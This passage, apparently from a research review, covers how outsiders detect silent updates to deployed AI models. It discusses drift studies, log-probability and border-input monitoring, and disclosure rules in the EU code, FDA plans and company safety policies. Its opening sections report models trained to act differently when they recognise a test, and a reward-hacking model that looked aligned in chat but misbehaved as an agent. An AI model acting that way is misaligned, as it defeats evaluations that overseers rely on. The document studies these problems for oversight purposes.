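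Kaplan reports that Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An outside auditor without access to the model's internals cannot make this adjustment. Kaplan also cites a more reassuring finding from Knecht and colleagues (2026) that when reasoning models mention being tested, it has little effect on what they do.

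Kaplan's probes were easy to recognize: two AI scorers gave them an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. He found no relation between how test-like a self-interest question looked and how far its answers had shifted, and the model mentioned testing most often in a condition that showed no shift. This suggests that test recognition did not drive his results. These results are weak evidence about a model that hides a change on purpose, because he did not train one and had no real users' questions for comparison. He suggests internal readings and unpredictable probes taken from real use as defenses, but his experiments do not test them against deliberate hiding.

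### From small models to commercial updates

Kaplan's models have eight or nine billion parameters, and he does not know whether reasoning hides a change as completely in larger ones. He also caused the change with thousands of examples of bad advice. A commercial update mixes many kinds of training, most of it well intended, and might shift behavior in ways his three sets of probes do not cover.

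The probes were also all chat questions, while developers increasingly use models as agents that carry out tasks. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to cheat during training and became misaligned more broadly. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved as an agent. Comparing it with a stable baseline on chat probes would not have revealed this misbehavior either.

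Finally, Kaplan had every version of his models and knew exactly how they differed. He did not test closed models or provider updates, where an outsider may not know that the model has been replaced.

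## Observation of deployed AI services

Outsiders who study a commercial AI service usually have only a model name, such as GPT-4, and the service's answers. They have to work out from these whether the model behind the name has changed since the last test.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to measure behavioral change in a deployed AI service. It compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered the same questions. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4's average reply also shrank from 638 characters to four, because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

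The first version of the study used only prime numbers. An early critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers and reported that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". On a test with only primes, that change in the usual answer would make accuracy collapse. But this can't be the whole explanation, because half of the 1,000 numbers in the revised study are composite, and a model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on them, not the March model's 84%. The results probably differ because the two studies used different composites. The critique excluded every number with a factor below 30, which removed about 95% of the composites in that range, including many easy ones that the March model could recognize.

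The coding result depended on how the programs were scored. The share of GPT-4's programs that worked exactly as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added text around the code. According to the critique, nobody had checked whether the code was correct, although Chen and colleagues define "directly executable" to include passing unit tests. When the extra text was stripped from the same answers, the share of programs that passed rose from about half to 70%. Both results are useful, since a company whose software ran the replies unedited would have experienced the drop.

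*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) mistakenly cites the fall to 10% as a change that happened without a new version. OpenAI offered the two models as separate, dated snapshots, so the study shows how far two openly labeled versions can differ. Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving or declining. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) was skeptical that they had declined, but thought the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here".

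### One name tested twice

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of a change behind an unchanged name in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They studied how chatbots respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns. Graders then rated the chatbot's harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, and its helpful behavior, such as suggesting outside support.

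The method came from SpiralBench, a benchmark whose original results dated from mid-August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of its conversations in early October through the same API name, gpt-5-chat-latest. The model had shown about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior in August, but in October human graders scored helpful behavior higher, by about 2.6 to one.

Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but the reversal is hard to dismiss. The same AI grader scored both rounds, and the API version of GPT-4o scored about the same in October as in August. If the grader or the simulated user had caused the reversal, GPT-4o's scores would probably have changed too.

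OpenAI had given some warning that the model could change. Its documentation describes gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias, as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, but a careful user would still not know when the model had changed or how. This change was an improvement, so an auditor who relied on the August results in October would have criticized a model that OpenAI no longer served under that name. If the change had made the model worse, the auditor would have vouched for a harmful model.

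### The API and the chat product

Most researchers test models through the API because they can automate it, but most people use a chat product. Kirgis and colleagues had assistants copy a simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o's score for harmful behavior was 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT, where it also referred users to help about 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two, and in the opposite direction.

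In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks. They submitted each question to the API and the chat product within seconds of each other, so an update between the two was unlikely to affect the comparison. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. Adding publicly circulated system prompts or changing the API's settings did not reliably remove the difference.

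Wang and colleagues could match the chat products to API models only approximately, because providers generally do not reveal which exact model a chat product uses. The gap between a product and its matched API model could come from a different model or from the software around the same model. In either case, a baseline measured through the API cannot be used for the chat product.

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, observed chat products for longer. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations twice a day to score 40 presidential actions and 15 proposed reforms. These questions have no answer key, but repeating them can still reveal a change. The two runs each day used identical prompts, so the difference between them measured the noise, much as Kaplan's repeated answers did. Vasilyev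 found three changes too large or too sustained to be ordinary variation.

On September 27, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a redesigned product. A private mode got a new name, and a day later the separate option for longer thinking disappeared. The chatbot's comments became three to four times longer, and its average confidence in its scores for presidential actions fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5. Mistral mentioned the migration in its release notes but did not name the model behind the new thinking mode in its documentation.

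Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data, but on six days it gave August. On those days its comments were 16% longer and it rated the reforms' effects as smaller. A model's statements about itself are poor evidence, but these independent measurements changed on the same days, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

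**Claude Opus 5.** On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 became more neutral. At its highest effort setting, it gave 14% of presidential actions a score of zero, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. Its usual behavior returned on the day of the release. Vasilyev chose the five days after looking at the data, so he also compared all days before the release with all days after it. Eleven of 12 measures still differed significantly.

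Vasilyev does not know what caused the Opus episode, and other users may have had a different experience. But an auditor who recorded a baseline that week would have stored unusual behavior as the standard, and the return to normal would have looked like a change. Repeating the measurements for a new baseline over several weeks guards against this.

### Detecting a change from token probabilities

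Full benchmarks are too expensive to run every hour on hundreds of services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller test that uses the prompt "x" and a one-token reply. Before a model chooses a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce. Some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually the top five to 20. Almost any change to a model's internal numbers shifts these values slightly, even if the chosen token stays the same.

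The values also vary a little between identical requests, because the provider's computers process requests in changing groups and on different chips. The test therefore compares averages. For each token *i*, the researchers average its log probability over the requests in the first period and again over those in the second. The test statistic is the average size of the difference over all *n* tokens:

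$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

To judge whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle the requests between the two periods many times and recalculate *S* each time. If the shuffled data rarely give a value as large as the real one, the service has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues first tried the method on 290 deliberately altered copies of five open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Across all the alterations, its AUC was 0.92, while a test made of 100 algebra questions scored 0.88 and one that compared longer replies scored 0.67. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents with this method, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the test of longer replies.

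The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model from a single provider, every hour for more than four months. They chose a strict alarm rule because nobody outside the companies knew when real changes had occurred. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0, which means the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

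This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had nine across 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none across 19. The researchers asked some of the providers about the earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

The count is probably too low, since the strict rule excluded most of the small shifts that the method could detect in the laboratory. Like any step comparison, comparing neighboring days can also miss gradual changes, so a provider that moved traffic to a new model over several weeks might never trigger the alarm. However, two of the 37 alarms were for free versions of models whose paid versions showed the same change, so the number of separate events may be smaller.

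Chauvin and colleagues stress that 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Publishing a model's weights therefore does not guarantee that a company runs exactly that model under its name. The count does not show that open-weight models are less stable than others, because most of the endpoints the researchers watched served open-weight models.

The method depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks there impossible.

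### Detecting a change from answers alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a method that removes the need for log probabilities. The method uses temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature zero a model should always choose the most likely token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model. But when two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny variations in the computation make the answer switch between them. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that the same answer appears every time.

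The researchers call these prompts border inputs. To find them, they send a service many very short prompts three times each and keep any that produce different answers. They found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then sample each chosen prompt 50 times to record a reference distribution *P*, and later compare it with a fresh sample *Q* by the total variation distance:

$$TV(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P(i) - Q(i)|$$

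If two answers each appeared half the time and now only one appears, the distance is 0.5. But even when the answers are still split evenly, three new samples will all agree a quarter of the time, so testing a single prompt would give many false alarms. The researchers therefore averaged the distance over five prompts.

This method reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered copies of nine open models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that used only answers reached 0.88 and cost $67.

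In a field test, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule. The test compared each day with the first distribution, so a gradual change could also add up to an alarm, whereas the log-probability alarm compared each day with the day before.

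One of the eight changes has a public explanation. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, reported in its changelog that it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on January 29. Although the old name included a version number, it now led to a different model about twice the size. Two more changes, on other hosts, may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model.

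### What an alarm establishes

An alarm from either method means the service's outputs have changed. The cause could be new training, a revised system prompt, quantization, or different chips. One of the 37 log-probability alarms was probably trivial, because the reported tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. This might happen if the host changed how it converts tokens into text.

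An alarm also doesn't show whether anyone is worse off. A correction that makes a model safer can change its reply to "x" as much as one that makes it more dangerous. The size of the change doesn't indicate harm either, since the test measures one token after a meaningless prompt and the harm might concern medical advice. Chauvin and colleagues sensibly suggest using cheap monitoring to decide when to run fuller tests. An auditor who gets an alarm should rerun the behavioral probes and compare the answers with stored ones. If the service offers only an alias, the old model may no longer be available, so the auditor needs to have saved its answers beforehand.

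Observers who skip the statistics also risk mistaking randomness for a change in the service. Chishti and colleagues saw a database program from Claude Sonnet 4 pass all their tests one day and fail one the next, and thought this suggested a silent change to Anthropic's systems. But they ran each prompt only three to five times. They report elsewhere that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, so ordinary randomness explains the failure just as well.

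### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Providers could save outsiders much of this investigation by publishing what they change. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for disclosing and retesting updates, and they also measured how much providers publish. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host models for others. It has 29 questions for the first group, on subjects such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. The maximum score is 37 points, or 35 for the two companies without a comparable chatbot.

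One rater scored every company from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. The rater also used Internet Archive copies of web pages to reconstruct what the documents had contained one, three, six and 12 months earlier. When no company met a criterion, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

The nine companies averaged 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. The average does not show how sharply scores differed between publishing safety results and connecting them to a particular model.

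| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Publishes safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documents a name that stays fixed to one snapshot | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Reports safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
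| Names the evaluated model by a fixed identifier | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the evaluated model is the one served | 0 |

Only Anthropic receives even partial credit for naming the model it evaluated. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is detailed, but it refers to gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. The API uses dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so readers can't tell which dated model produced the published scores.

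Even when an API response names an exact snapshot, users cannot independently confirm that the model, system prompt and safety filters are the ones the company tested, because the provider supplies the name. The host Replicate comes closest to solving this. It labels each version with a content hash, a code calculated from the files, so any change to them produces a different code. An auditor who saves the hash can later request the identical version, provided that Replicate runs the files that match the hash.

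The scorecard's text and tables disagree in places. The text says four companies document changes in the behavior of existing versions, but the score shows three. Abraham and Bucknall call Cohere the highest-scoring company, which is true only as a percentage of the points available to it (62.9%, against OpenAI's 62.2%). Averaging the companies' percentages gives 45.0%, not 44.4%. The hosts' scores seem generous, since six of the seven hosts scored three out of four although only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it stores its models and only Replicate offered content hashes. None of these discrepancies affects the main result, which depends on the zero in the table's last row.

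A more general limitation is that only one person scored the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. This hardly matters when judging whether a changelog exists, but it matters more when judging whether a changelog adequately describes changes in behavior, which is also where the count is inconsistent. The scorecard also uses only public evidence, so a company with a low score may keep excellent records internally.

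### Snapshots and aliases in practice

DeepSeek's API has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and in 19 months the model behind that name changed across ten documented releases. DeepSeek listed these releases in a changelog, so an attentive user could have followed them. But a company that recorded a baseline for deepseek-chat and never read the changelog would have kept comparing new answers with those of a model that DeepSeek had replaced several times.

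A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. An undated name used to suggest an alias, but since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used undated names for fixed snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall seem to have confused the two, since they list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in one passage and describe names of that generation as fixed in another. An auditor should check the provider's documentation for each name and record what the provider promised on the day of the test.

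The same model can also behave differently at different companies and remain available for different lengths of time. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until September 10. An auditor who needs an old reference model may find it at another company after the developer has withdrawn it. Before relying on that copy, the auditor should compare its answers with those saved from the original service.

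Contracts are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting independent benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms forbid it explicitly. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, prohibit using their services to develop competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Academic researchers evidently still test these companies' models, as Wang and colleagues did, but an auditor who works for a rival or depends on continued access has reason to be cautious.

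### A missing history

Holst and colleagues could audit trials years after the trials ended because a public body, rather than the research teams, kept the registry histories. AI companies keep changelogs on their own websites and decide what to include. Only two of the nine publish theirs in an easily machine-readable form, so a large audit would be slow even if the entries were complete. For earlier versions of other documents, Abraham and Bucknall had to rely on whatever the Internet Archive had saved.

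A registry history shows exactly which words changed, so an auditor can judge whether the new outcome is easier to meet, whereas automated monitoring of an API gives the date of a change but almost nothing about its content. The redirected Mistral model is informative because monitoring detected the change and the changelog identified the replacement.

An auditor who starts monitoring today also cannot measure how gpt-5-chat-latest behaved in August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues could make their comparison only because someone else had run the same conversations that month and kept the results.

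## Rules and company policies on updated models

AI companies decide what goes into their changelogs, unless a rule requires them to record more. Several sets of rules now cover updated models: a European code of practice, US policy on medical software, laws in California and New York, and the companies' own safety policies. These rules mostly address severe dangers, such as biological weapons, and were not designed to control baseline resets. But writing them still required deciding what a developer should compare a new version with, who chooses the comparison, when a change calls for new tests, and what happens to the old results.

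### The EU's safe reference model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, these are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Act is vague about what their developers must do. The safety chapter of a voluntary code dated July 10, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies the details. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

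The chapter formalizes the idea of a reference model. It lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if the model compares well with a "safe reference model". The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so it could choose one reference for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons. Each comparison is between single versions, so a developer can also compare an update with an earlier version of the same model.

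A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.
- The developer making the comparison knows enough about it. The code assumes this for a company's own models. For anyone else's, the company needs all the information a full assessment would take, including the model's parameters, the numbers set by training.
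- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A new model is then similarly safe or safer if it also meets three:

- Its developer does not foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- It scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, within "a negligible margin of error".
- Its developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

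A lower benchmark score counts as safer. That suits tests of dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes, but not refusal rates, where a drop is the warning sign. A developer would have to count the harmful requests the model complied with instead. Otherwise a model that was no more capable but much less cautious could meet the benchmark condition, and only the last condition could exclude it. That condition mainly covers known differences, so a developer that had never measured caution might have nothing to declare.

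The chapter gives no number for the margin. Developers may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, but they must also build in "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, and these two rules can conflict. Suppose the reference scores 40% on a test of dangerous biology knowledge, the new model scores 41%, and the difference has a margin of error of two points. The developer could argue that the scores are equal within the error. An official could reply that the true rise might be three points, and that the safety margin exists to rule this out. A non-inferiority test would require the developer to settle this argument by fixing the margin before seeing the scores.

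Models released before July 10, 2025 can serve as references even if they never went through a full assessment under the code. This exemption does little for today's leading models, which are far more capable than anything from that time and would fail the benchmark condition. It matters more for cheaper models and for minor updates to old ones.

### Which duties the status relaxes

A developer normally describes its risk assessment in a Model Report to the AI Office. The developer also has to involve outsiders before and after the release. If a model qualifies as similarly safe, several of these duties don't apply.

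| Duty | Usual rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation in the risk assessment | Qualified independent evaluators test the model, if the developer can find any | Not required for that risk |
| Outside access after release | Independent evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| Regular reporting | Updated Model Report at least every six months for a company's most capable models | Not required if the status covers every identified risk |
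| Publication | Summary of the Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The developer still has to assess the risks itself before release and explain in the Model Report why the new model and its reference meet the conditions, so the AI Office can check the reasoning. But the exemptions remove independent evaluators and the public from the process, and they are the people most likely to question a convenient choice of reference. There is a reasonable case for the exemptions when the two models are alike, because repeating an expensive outside evaluation would add little, but that case depends on a comparison that the developer designs and runs.

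### Whether comparisons can form a chain

A developer might find model B similarly safe to model A and then want to use B as the reference for model C. The code doesn't mention or forbid such chains, and its text can be read in two ways.

On the permissive reading, B qualifies because its developer assessed it, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, as the first condition for a reference requires. The stricter reading relies on the rule for a reference that loses its status. The developer then has six months to find another reference or apply the full code to the model that depended on the old one, including "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the risk assessment. On this reading, if B's developer skipped parts of the assessment, B was never fully assessed and can't be a reference for C.

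The stricter reading fits the code's purpose better, and Samwald and colleagues ask readers to interpret the code in light of that purpose. A developer could still reasonably argue for the permissive reading. The AI Office could settle the question with one sentence of guidance.

If chains are allowed, small accepted increases could add up, as they did under the Reset policy in Feng and colleagues' simulations. Unlike Reset, the code also requires each model's risks to be acceptable in absolute terms, measured against levels the developer defines in its safety framework, so a long enough chain of increases would eventually reach a limit. However, developers have to define these levels by capability and may leave out tendencies, so a gradual loss of caution might never reach any of them. Developers can also revise the levels.

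A chain could also delay corrections. If A lost its status, the developer would have six months to reassess B. If B then turned out to be unacceptable, C would lose its reference and a second six months would begin, so C might keep its lighter duties for a year after the first problem appeared. A serious incident could shorten the delay, since an incident involving one model is a reason to update the reports on similar models.

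### Triggers and records in the code

Apart from these comparisons, developers mainly have to do new work when there is a material change. A developer must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include better evaluation methods and material changes in a model's abilities or tendencies through further training, new tools or more computing power during use. When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change.

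The developer judges what is material, so a company that made ten small updates could decide each time that the change was not material. The six-monthly report partly closes this gap. A company can skip that report if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last one. This exemption omits the word "materially" and measures change from the last report instead of the last update, so ten small updates do count as a change. But a company can also skip the report if the model has similarly safe status, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month.

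The rules on keeping results are fairly strong. Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The Model Report must explain how they ran and scored each test and how the scores compare across versions and settings. It must also include at least five random samples of questions and answers from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show an official what a test looks like, but far too few to regrade it with a new scorer.

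Developers must protect a model's parameters until they publish or securely delete them, but they do not have to keep the old model itself. They may therefore delete a reference model while later models still depend on the comparison with it, and nobody could then run new probes on it.

Whenever a developer updates its framework or a Model Report, it must add a changelog with a version number, a date and an account of how and why it made the change. This is close to a registry history, except that the AI Office receives the updated document within five business days, while the public gets at most a summary.

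### Change control plans for medical software

The FDA asks manufacturers to describe future updates before they make them. Its 2019 proposal, which prompted Feng and colleagues' work, became draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). RAPS (2024) reported that the final version added a section on version control. The agency replaced that version in August 2025 with the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

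A plan has three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and release them, and an assessment of their effects. Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. It might plan to retrain the software on images from newer scanners and release the new version only if it passes certain tests. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original product. After that, the company can make the planned changes without applying again each time.

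The manufacturer proposes the comparison before the modified software exists, and a regulator has to agree to it, so nobody can choose the comparator or the pass mark after seeing the new version's scores. Adaptive trials rely on the same safeguard.

Many devices reach the US market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an older device, called the predicate. The predicate may have been cleared the same way, and critics of this long-standing route call the gradual change that results predicate creep. When Congress wrote change control plans into law in 2022, it prohibited one form of this. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, only the version the FDA originally cleared or approved can serve as a predicate, without the changes made later under the plan. If the stroke software has gone through six planned updates, a competitor's new product must still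 be compared with the version the FDA reviewed.

That rule applies to the next product, so it does not cover how a manufacturer compares successive updates within its own plan. A plan that tested each version only against the previous one would repeat the Reset policy. To prevent creep within the plan, the manufacturer would also have to test each version against the originally authorized one.

AI companies could copy the timing of these plans more easily than the content. A maker of stroke software knows what its product is for and can check the software's answers against confirmed diagnoses. A chatbot developer can't list every modification it will make next year, but it could commit in advance to which earlier versions it will test each new one against and how much the scores may differ.

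### Anthropic's comparators

The major AI companies write, publish and revise their own policies on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, the company must also publish an analysis of any newly released model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public.

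Comparing each new model with the last one Anthropic publicly analyzed helps keep a series of small gains from going unexamined. Suppose Anthropic analyzes one model and then releases four more, each slightly more capable than the last. If it publishes no further analysis, all four are compared with the original model, so the gains add up until they trigger a new analysis. But a system card counts as a public analysis, and Anthropic publishes one with most new models. If every card briefly discusses the relevant risks, the comparator changes with every release and most of this protection is lost.

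For public releases, this trigger also depends on capability alone. An equally capable but more deceptive model would not set it off, although the next regular Risk Report would have to cover the model's behavior.

An earlier commitment used a fixed reference model. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Because the reference model is fixed, the threshold cannot drift as new models are released, but eventually every new model will require a report.

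Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also used competitors as a standard. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all rivals with comparably advanced models can make a convincing case for safety, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying its own models if necessary. The policy also lets Anthropic argue that a model's "marginal risk" is smaller because other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway.

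A comparator of this kind can drift even if no company resets it. If each developer accepts slightly more risk because the others have, the industry can end up accepting far more risk than it did at first, even though each decision was defensible. Anthropic's policy has two protections against this, though neither limits the total risk. The company must state when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk.

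Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. This argument is sensible alongside the three others Anthropic gives, which include tests of the current models. It would be weak on its own, because a problem that had grown slowly through several generations would be part of that experience.

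### How Anthropic records its revisions

Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year. Its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. Old versions remain on its website, some with the changes marked. The following changelog entries are among the most relevant to baselines.

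| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments every six months of accumulated improvements, up from three; no more fixed tests | Teams were rushing, and the best tests changed too often to fix in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats did not depend on theft |
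| 3.0, February 2026 | Company's own plans separated from its recommendations for the industry | One developer cannot keep the total risk low alone |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress does not count as crossing the threshold for automated AI research | The threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration |

The 2024 entry followed a breach of Anthropic's first policy, which had named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. Anthropic used different tasks, which it considered a stronger test, without first updating the policy as the text arguably required. It also finished one round of evaluations three days late. Anthropic itself reported both lapses on the day it published a new policy with a longer interval between evaluations and no fixed tests.

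Anthropic's replacement of the tests resembles a researcher's editing a registry entry to match a finished paper, except that Anthropic disclosed the change. The disclosure makes a large difference because readers can disagree with the reasons. However, they learned of the replaced tests only after the evaluations were over, and from Anthropic, which had chosen the replacements.

The 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under that security standard. The company's reasons may be sound, but they would have been more persuasive a year earlier, when nobody knew which model would have to meet the standard. Dates in a changelog let readers check this kind of timing.

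Version 3.0 made the largest change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organization, says the first policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that a pause by one careful developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account that accompanied the release, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments, though many people had taken them as binding. The changelog entry for version 3.0 has only two sentences and a link to an explanation elsewhere, while the entry for version 3.4 describes five smaller changes in detail, so the length of an entry is not a reliable guide to the importance of a revision.

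Under the changed research threshold in version 3.4, AI must double the rate of progress, and progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly. Anthropic measures progress partly by "effective scaleup", the combined gain from more computing power and better algorithms. In its illustration, if a normal year multiplies effective scaleup by 9, then doubling the rate of progress means multiplying it by 81. Now suppose that progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI tools, and that the tools keep it at 9. The tools have doubled the rate, because two years at a factor of 3 also make 9. But the model does not cross the threshold, because in this example the best sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly was already 9.

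The historical rate is a good comparator in one respect, because Anthropic can't raise it by letting progress speed up. The reason for the revision is also coherent. The timing is again a weakness, because the company had written in February that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of this threshold. A change to a threshold deserves more scrutiny when models are close to it.

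Anthropic handles its safety goals more simply, with an archive of those it has completed or meaningfully changed, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026). One goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of January 1, 2027, was for Anthropic to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported completing it in October and removed it from the current list. The archive still shows the original wording and both dates, so readers can judge the result against what the company first promised.

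### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In the April 2025 version of its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Competitors' conduct can alter the standard under both this policy and Anthropic's, but one such release by a single rival could be enough under OpenAI's.

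That revision also shows that an announced update can include changes the company doesn't disclose. OpenAI published a list of what was new, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the list didn't mention a dropped requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned versions of its models. The earlier version was public, so anyone could check his claim.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to repeat evaluations each time effective computing power had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's 2024 policy set these thresholds at fourfold growth and six months. Both are measured from the last evaluation, so a series of small updates can eventually trigger a new one even if no single update would. In September 2025, Google DeepMind described a trigger based on a fixed level of danger. Before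 it launches a model that has reached a critical level of some dangerous capability, it reviews a detailed argument that the risks are manageable. This trigger requires no comparison with an earlier model, but it does not detect changes below the critical level.

### A declared change in the standard of behavior

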